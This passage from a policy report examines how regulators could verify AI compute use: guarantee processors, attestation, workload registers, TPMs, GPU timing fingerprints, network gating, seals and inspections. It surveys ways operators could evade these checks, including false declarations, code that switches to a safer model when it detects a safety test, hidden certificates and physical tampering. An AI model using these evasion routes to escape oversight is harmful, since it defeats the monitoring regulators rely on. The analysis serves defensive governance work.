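Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which carries data between servers and often has its own processor. But an agent that runs on one server may send very little through that card. The card would have to read the model directly from the GPUs' memory, and Petrie and Aarne found in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocks other companies' devices from doing this.

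Ansari's 2026 review puts these proposals on a common scale. Ansari read the literature on computing controls from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering work on hardware security, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. The scale has four grades, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist.
- "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.
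- "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- "Speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

| Mechanism | Grade in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attesting a job from a TEE | Requires R&D |
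| Claims checked by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Attestation tied to a renewable licence | Near-term with commercial TEEs; requires R&D to resist governments |
| Licensing and registering large training runs | Currently deployable for reports to a regulator; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware |

The grades summarise other people's published work, and Ansari did not test any hardware. At least one reason for the grades is out of date, because Ansari marks down TEEs partly for Nvidia's confidential computing not supporting jobs on several GPUs, which it now does. The low grade still seems fair for a workload register, because the GPUs' attestation reports do not identify the job.

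Ansari considers the H100's existing performance counters the cheapest way to start counting operations, but they are also the easiest to cheat because their designers meant them for debugging. Ansari therefore suggests using the counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud providers, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

### False declarations

A declaration is only useful if the operator can't easily lie in it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre to serve users and 20% for training, when the whole site is being used for one large training run. The developer could also present one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

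One proposal would make every accelerator's work traceable. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of accelerators and the number of operations each has done. Whenever its accelerator sends data, the processor sends the list too, and the receiving processor adds any new names and keeps the higher number for each. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back, A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. A single running total would have counted A's work twice and reached 5,000. If the whole data centre were training one model, its chips would have to share results, and the lists would show this.

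The developer could still disguise results from an earlier run as outside data and bring them back into the cluster. The processors could require an auditor's approval for outside data, or a delay of several months before anyone could use it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

For inference, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier rerun the declared model on a random sample of logged prompts and compare the answers. If a share *p* of the answers came from some other model, and every such answer fails the comparison, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is:

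1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 5% false answers and a sample of 100, this is 99.4%. The verifier would first have to control the small random differences between runs, which Baker and colleagues think is cheap for inference. The operator could also try the following:

- They could declare the same work several times to explain extra GPU-hours. The verifier could look for duplicates and expect operators to save and reuse repeated answers.
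- They could add useless calculations to the declared code and never run them. Baker and colleagues propose checking the code with a compiler and an AI model, but consider this the hardest kind of padding to catch.
- They could write code that switches to a safer model whenever it receives a safety test. The verifier could require intermediate results to match as well as the final answers.
- They could label an AI job as something else, such as a physics simulation. The verifier could inspect the code, use a separate checking method for simulations, or make operators run them on other chips.

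Baker and colleagues admit that these defences are rules of thumb, have had only limited testing and may be open to new attacks. Verifiers could keep the records and recheck them as methods improve, which might deter an operator who fears later discovery.

Even with these defences, an operator could lie to a register of agents about what a model is used for. It could register a customer-service chatbot built on an open-weight model, then use the same model and serving software for an agent that breaks into other companies' systems. The weights, code and operation counts would match the declaration, and rerunning the prompts would reproduce the answers. Only the content of the prompts and answers would show the difference. Baker and colleagues include usage data in the declarations, so a verifier could look for prompts that don't fit the registered purpose. But to enforce registration this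 way, someone, or at least software in a TEE, would have to inspect customers' conversations.

### The unregistered agent and its certificate

The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues describe don't stop the operator from starting the agent on the eight-GPU server. The system software signs a certificate for the unregistered model, and a verifier who receives it can find that the register has no matching entry. If the operator hides the certificate, the chip's count or a meter on the server can reveal that one is missing. But the verifier would probably never ask for this server's certificates, because Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

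The software route has even less effect. If the operator uses recording software, an auditor can later find the agent's model and code in the signed record, but an agent run on ordinary software leaves no record.

A guarantee processor could block the agent before its first answer if the processor's rules required a current register entry for the weights. The agent would still start if the operator had registered another job with the same model and software. The processor's owners might also choose to exempt small users. The 2024 interim report suggests letting every chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, so that governments can't keep adding restrictions. A limit meant for the largest training runs would almost certainly allow a group of eight GPUs, so the operator could switch to the basic rules and run the agent.

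## Older, unmanaged and tampered-with hardware

Most of the gates described so far need hardware that supports them, and many of the world's AI accelerators don't. Some are too old to sign a report, and others come from makers that don't use Nvidia's certificates. The gates also don't cover a capable GPU if its owner leaves confidential-computing mode off, or if only the owner knows where it is. An owner with enough skill and time might also make a machine attest falsely.

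### How many accelerators could take part

The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, press reports and analysts' figures. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. About half came from Nvidia, which provided over 66% of the computing power. The table gives estimates by chip type from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The totals for the A100, H20, Google and AMD chips are sums of quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

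| Chips | Units shipped | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 (the generation before Hopper) | about 1.0 million | 2022–2023 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 4.3 million | to October 2025 |
| Nvidia H20 (a slower Hopper chip for China) | about 960,000 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 million | to October 2025 |
| Google TPUs | about 3.3 million | late 2022 to 2024 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | to the end of 2025 |
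| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | about 1.25 million | 2024–2025 |
| AMD Instinct | about 310,000 | January to September 2024 |

The H100, H200, B200 and B300 support Nvidia's confidential-computing mode and total 6.8 million chips, about a third of the 20 million. Nvidia's own count, which excludes China, is similar at 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs. These totals are an upper limit on the GPUs that a gate built on this mode could cover, because each GPU also needs a suitable processor beside it and its owner must have turned the mode on. There seems to be no public count of GPUs that meet both conditions.

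Measured by computing power, the share is much higher. Epoch AI rates an A100 at about 0.32 of an H100, so the million A100s and A800s are worth:

1,017,000 × 0.315 ≈ 320,000 H100s

These chips are about 5% of the 20 million chips but less than 2% of total computing power, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all of Nvidia's share of that power comes from Hopper and Blackwell. A regulator worried about giant training runs could therefore almost ignore the A100, but not if the goal is to find every agent, because an agent may need only one server.

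Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives rough figures, with ranges that typically span a factor of two. It counts chips that have been delivered but not installed, as well as chips that have since been retired. It leaves out A100s sold before 2022 and all consumer graphics cards. Consumer cards probably provide little of the world's AI computing power, since Nvidia makes close to 90% of its revenue from data centres, but a great many are privately owned.

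### How long old chips stay in use

Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so an A100 sold at the end of 2023 might run until the end of 2029. Developers of the most advanced models stop training on a chip design sooner. For designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last leading model trained on it was 3.9 years. But an owner who stops using a chip for training can still use it to run models, or sell it.

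Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investment firm, counts how often research papers mention each chip. The A100 had 15,327 mentions, almost unchanged from the year before, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. Mentions of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, rose 9% to 6,557. Mentions of the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, fell by 34%, but Alpay and Alpay (2026) still rented one for their tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

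Old chips make up a smaller share of total computing power each year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. More than 10 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2025. If growth continued at that rate, more than 25 million would ship in 2026, and the A100s and A800s would fall below 1% of the total even if all of them stayed in use.

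Hopper GPUs will also become old hardware, and a gate that exists only in future chips won't cover them. In December 2025, according to the think tank IFP, Hopper GPUs were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If makers started selling chips with built-in operating licences in 2029, H100s sold in 2025 could still be running without one in 2031.

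### Accelerators from other makers

Nvidia's attestation service can't verify another company's chips, so a register would need certificates and reference values from each maker. AMD's SEV-SNP attests a virtual machine on an AMD processor, but its signed measurement does not cover an AMD accelerator in the same server. Someone registering a job on AMD's Instinct chips can therefore attest the software that starts it, but would need separate evidence about the accelerators.

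Google and Amazon are less of a problem because they have mostly kept their chips in their own data centres and know where each one is. In 2025 Amazon introduced attestation for its rented machines, including those with its AI chips. Amazon's hardware signs a report on the software image that the customer starts, so the image could be checked against a register. Google's Private AI Compute service runs on TPUs, and Google said it planned further attestation. In both cases, the company that signs the evidence also runs the machines. The evidence can therefore be used to check customers, but it gives a regulator no independent check on the company itself.

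Google and Broadcom, which produce the TPU together, have decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies such as the AI developer Anthropic. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Once a TPU is in another company's building, Google's own records are no longer enough to locate it.

Huawei's researchers published a design for confidential computing on Ascend chips in 2024. Even if Huawei built it into every chip, a foreign regulator would still have to accept Huawei's root certificate, and Chinese regulators have the same problem with Nvidia's. Smaller Chinese makers add to the problem, including Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, up from about 25,000 the year before.

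Epoch AI does not track Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi or the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks that together they provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The register would need an arrangement for each of them, which is a lot of work for a small share of computing power. A common standard might be easier to agree on for new chips, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, though Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

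### Resold and smuggled chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government could reach most of it through agreements with these five companies. The remaining 29% is spread among cloud start-ups, universities, hospitals, banks and individuals. If the estimated total of 20 million H100-equivalents is right, their share is about 5.8 million, enough for 725,000 servers with eight H100s each.

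A register that lists only the first buyer is out of date as soon as a company sells its old servers to a dealer, who has little reason to report who buys them next. The law could require the seller to report each sale, as it does for cars in many countries, and keep the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms the sale. This would work for honest sellers, and it would give investigators a name to start from when a chip disappeared.

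Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would fill 82,500 eight-GPU servers and would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. These GPUs are genuine, so many of them could pass attestation, but their owners want to avoid registration and would not request it.

### What a single old server can run

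An eight-GPU server with the larger version of the A100 has 8 × 80 = 640 GB of GPU memory. Qwen 3.5, the open-weight model that Nvidia used for its speed tests in July 2026, has 397 billion parameters. The weights alone take:

- 397 GB at one byte per parameter, a common format for running models
- about 199 GB at half a byte, which costs some accuracy

Either version fits, with at least 243 GB left for the text the model is working on. The half-byte version would also fit in eight 32 GB V100s, although their memory would be nearly full and newer software is dropping support for them. Eight A100s do about as much arithmetic as two and a half H100s, so answers would come more slowly than on a modern server, but an agent that works unattended overnight may not need to be faster.

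The unregistered agent will run if the operator launches it on this server. The A100 has no confidential-computing mode, so it has no ready state to withhold. Fleet Intelligence can't block a job, and a firmware licence would require Nvidia to write an update for a GPU it stopped selling years ago.

### Coverage of a sample fleet

A company with 100 servers of eight GPUs each might own the following mix. The last column is in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's ratios for the A100 and AMD's MI300X and assuming a B200 equals 2.3 H100s.

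| Servers | Number | Can a gate on the ready state work? | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, mode on | 10 | Yes | 184 |
| H100, mode on | 25 | Yes | 200 |
| H100, suitable processor, mode off | 15 | After a change of settings | 120 |
| H100, older processor | 15 | After moving the GPUs to new hosts | 120 |
| A100 | 25 | No | 63 |
| AMD MI300X | 10 | No | 106 |
| Total | 100 | | 793 |

Today the gate covers 35 servers, which hold 384 of 793 H100-equivalents, or 48% of the computing power. Turning the mode on in the next 15 servers would raise coverage to 50 servers and 64%. New hosts for the other H100s would bring it to 65 servers and 79%, but they are expensive, and the company may prefer to wait until it replaces those servers anyway.

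Each of the remaining 35 servers could hold an agent with a large open-weight model. For finding agents, the number of servers is a better measure of coverage than computing power. The A100s are a quarter of the machines but provide only 8% of the computing power, so a company that reported its coverage by computing power would make the gap look about a third of its actual size.

### Attesting the host with a TPM

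Most servers from the A100's time have a TPM, a small security processor that records what the machine loads at start-up. TPMs can cover the 65 servers in the sample fleet that the ready-state gate misses today. The company would build an approved operating system that starts only registered containers and records each one's hash as it starts. A management server would request a signed report from every TPM each hour. If a report didn't match both the approved values and the register, it would alert staff and withdraw that machine's passwords and network access.

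Attestation through the host's TPM works with any accelerator, because the TPM records the host's software. To cover the model as well, the approved system would have to hash the weights. For a 200 GB model on ordinary disks, this would delay the start by several minutes, which most jobs can tolerate.

A TPM provides weaker evidence than a confidential virtual machine. It does not protect the memory of running programs, so an administrator who found a flaw in the approved system could change a job after the measurement. The TPM also does not identify the GPUs in the machine. The approved software can list their serial numbers, but somebody could move the GPUs to a server with no TPM and no approved system, and the old host would still pass its checks.

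A company can tolerate these weaknesses because the staff who run its servers are mostly not trying to deceive their employer, and the usual failure is a forgotten job or a machine that nobody updated. Attestation is less useful to a regulator, because an owner who boots a different system loses nothing.

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Cloud customers can also check a GPU without any key in the chip. Alpay and Alpay wrote a small program that an ordinary customer can run on a rented Nvidia GPU. The GPU's cores are grouped into streaming multiprocessors, which sit at different distances from the memory. The program makes one multiprocessor at a time fetch data from many places in memory and counts the clock cycles each fetch takes. The pattern in the resulting table of delays comes from the chip's physical layout.

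They tested five rented GPUs and checked three claims:

- **Is it the same chip as before?** They ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and repeated the measurement 358 times. A typical group's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, out of about 350, and each new table correlated with the first at better than 0.9997.
- **Is it the type of chip the customer is paying for?** The H200's memory showed two halves, with a penalty of 31 cycles for crossing between them. The B200, which joins two pieces of silicon, split 74 groups to 74 with a penalty of 30 cycles. The V100 showed no split.
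- **Is it where the provider says?** They timed signals from 169 internet measurement points to the B200, discarded one that gave an impossible result, and placed the server within 44 km of the claimed data centre. All 11 false locations failed.

Location checks were much less precise elsewhere. One placed a V100 within 270 km of its stated site. Another, for a server in Bulgaria, instead timed signals to 30 fixed points. It could narrow the position only to a continent and could not rule out Reykjavik.

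In Alpay and Alpay's identity test, a classifier assigned all 358 groups of cores to the right chip, but it was choosing between an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of groups. A regulator would want to tell one RTX 5090 from another, which they didn't test and for which they rely on earlier research.

The larger difficulty for a register is that only the person running the program has good reason to trust the result. The certificate consists of hashes of the code, settings and measurements, and anyone can check that they agree. But it isn't signed with a secret key, so an owner could send in old or invented measurements with matching hashes. The method protects a customer who runs the program on a provider's machine. A regulator would have to run it on the owner's machine, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can refuse or cut the power.

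During a visit, an inspector who measured a server last year could still use the program to confirm in minutes that its GPUs are the same type, and perhaps the same chips, without relying on a label. The program needs no help from the manufacturer, which makes it suitable for old Nvidia GPUs. But it identifies only the hardware, since a chip's delay table is the same whichever AI model the owner runs.

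### Refusing network access

A company can configure its network switches to keep every server on an isolated segment until the server passes a TPM or GPU attestation, and then allow traffic to internal databases, email and the internet. This covers hardware of every generation and maker because the switches control the connection. In the sample fleet, all 100 servers would have to pass one of these attestations before an agent on them could reach any of these destinations.

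The agent would still start on a server that failed the check, with a model and some files already on the disk, but it could do no harm outside that machine. For the people responsible for stopping agents, that is nearly as good as preventing it from starting. The remaining risk is a second connection, such as a guest network that doesn't check servers, so the company has to know about every connection out of the building.

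To do the same for a whole country, a regulator would have to require internet providers to check all their customers' machines. Most customers have no AI accelerator, and providers would have trouble telling which ones do. Refusal by individual services is more realistic, and a government could start with its own departments.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

Seals and cameras can show whether somebody has opened or moved a machine. Numbered seals on a server's case and rack let an inspector see whether anyone has replaced a GPU since the last visit, and a camera covers the time between visits. Seals and cameras don't record which job is running, so they can only supplement other checks. A sealed server with a TPM gives much better evidence than a TPM alone, because the GPUs that passed the last inspection are probably still inside.

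Inspections can find a job as well as a machine, if the inspector may look at running processes. A company can inspect all its servers because its staff have the passwords. An outside inspector usually looks at a sample. If five of 100 servers run unregistered jobs and the inspector picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 68%

If only one server is running such a job, the chance is 20%. Four visits a year with new random choices raise it to 59%, if the job is still running each time. An operator who expects the visit can stop the job that morning.

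The number of servers also limits what a regulator can inspect. An inspector who checked five servers a day for 220 days a year would see 1,100. Checking each of the 725,000 server-equivalents outside the five largest owners once a year would therefore take about 660 inspectors worldwide. That is affordable, but most visits would only confirm that a university or bank was running what it had declared.

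Inspectors have to find the building first, and electricity use can help them find large sites. Ansari gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kW on average. But an eight-GPU A100 server draws roughly 6.4 kW including cooling and other overheads, about as much as a home car charger, and nobody would notice it on an office electricity bill. Ansari also describes software that identified AI training from power, network and GPU readings with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result came from a cooperative system, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. Detecting training also wouldn't reveal an agent running a finished model.

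### Retiring old chips

The company in the example could also replace its 25 A100 servers with eight H100 servers, because the A100s do about as much arithmetic as 63 H100s. At $25,000 per GPU, the average that Nvidia's figures imply, the new GPUs would cost $1.6 million, excluding the rest of each server. The chips' maximum power draw would fall from 80 kW to about 45 kW, and the savings on electricity would offset part of the cost.

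The 25 old servers hold 16,000 GB of memory and the eight new ones about 5,100 GB, so a company that keeps many models loaded, most of them idle, would need more than eight replacements.

The company also has to destroy the A100s it retires, because selling them would pass the risk of unregistered agents to a buyer who may be less careful. A government could pay owners to hand chips in, but replacing the computing power of all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would take about 320,000 H100s, or $8 billion. This seems poor value when the A100s and A800s will mostly wear out by 2029. For a single company, though, retirement closes a gap that no software can close completely.

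| Substitute | For a company with its own fleet | For a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| TPM attestation of the host | Good, the best general option for old servers | Weak unless something depends on the result |
| Timing measurements | Good for checking rented GPUs | Some help to an inspector on site |
| Refusing network access | Good, covers every kind of chip | Limited to services that agree to refuse |
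| Seals and cameras | Useful in shared or distant data centres | Useful with inspections |
| Inspection | Easy, can cover every server | Good at known sites, slow and costly for small ones |
| Retirement | Good if it destroys the chips | Expensive, and chips abroad remain |

The company has the better options because it already controls the machines. For each old server, it can combine a TPM, network checks and a retirement date, which would cover nearly all of its fleet without new chips.

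### An owner who tampers with the machine

An owner who wants to cheat and has the machine in their own building is harder to guard against than a forgetful employee. Chip makers say fairly openly that confidential computing was not meant to stop such an owner. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP puts attacks on the memory bus of a running machine outside its scope because they need considerable local access and resources. Intel said in 2025 that its memory encryption does not protect integrity against attackers with physical capabilities. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode depends on a protected virtual machine running on an AMD or Intel processor, so these exclusions apply to the whole server. Researchers with physical access have defeated the protections of modern servers.

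The makers' position is reasonable for their customers. A bank that rents a cloud server wants protection from the provider's administrators and other tenants, and the provider guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. A workload register, however, may need protection from the person with physical access to the hardware. Firmware updates can't fully fix this, since the exclusion reflects how the makers designed the hardware.

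A tampered machine is also worse for the register than an old one. An A100 server has no valid GPU report, so staff know to treat it with suspicion. A tampered server might pass every check and appear in the register as running a hospital's chatbot while it runs something else, so staff would have no reason to investigate it.

Several measures can limit the damage from tampering. Every chip has its own key, so compromising one machine doesn't help an owner compromise the next. A verifier that keeps a log could detect the same chip attesting from two places on the same day, or a registered job whose electricity use doesn't match the declared work. The manufacturer could then revoke that chip's certificate. Apple's requirement of evidence from two independent makers also makes tampering harder, as would the sealed enclosures and thousands of security blocks that researchers have proposed for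 future chips.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

A tamper-proof machine would resist any attempt to interfere with it. No maker of ordinary servers promises this, and it is probably unattainable against a government with a laboratory. A tamper-evident machine only has to make interference visible afterwards. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals and cameras at nuclear sites. The agency aims to make it likely that a state diverting uranium will be detected, not to make diversion impossible.

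Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced groups and states, and the standard suits some of them better than others. A cloud company that broke a seal would risk its contracts and its supply of new chips, so the threat of discovery may be enough to deter it. A state controls the site and could delay inspectors, although refusing them entry would itself be a warning sign. A smuggled server has no seal, and whoever holds it has no reason to expect an inspection.

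The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for agents than for large training runs. A state that diverts uranium still has a lot of work to do before it has a weapon, and inspectors plan their visits around that delay. An AI agent can finish its task in an afternoon and copy itself elsewhere. If inspectors check a seal every 90 days, they will find a break 45 days after it happens on average, and 90 days after at worst.

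An electronic seal could close most of that gap by reporting immediately when somebody opens the case and by making the server fail its next attestation. The owner could block the report, but the missing signal would be grounds for a visit. Either way, an inspector would still have to go there. A regulator could justify keeping an inspector within an hour's drive of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs. The seal would cost little for a single server with eight A100s in a rented office, but the hour's drive would cost more than the risk could justify unless investigators already suspected the owner.
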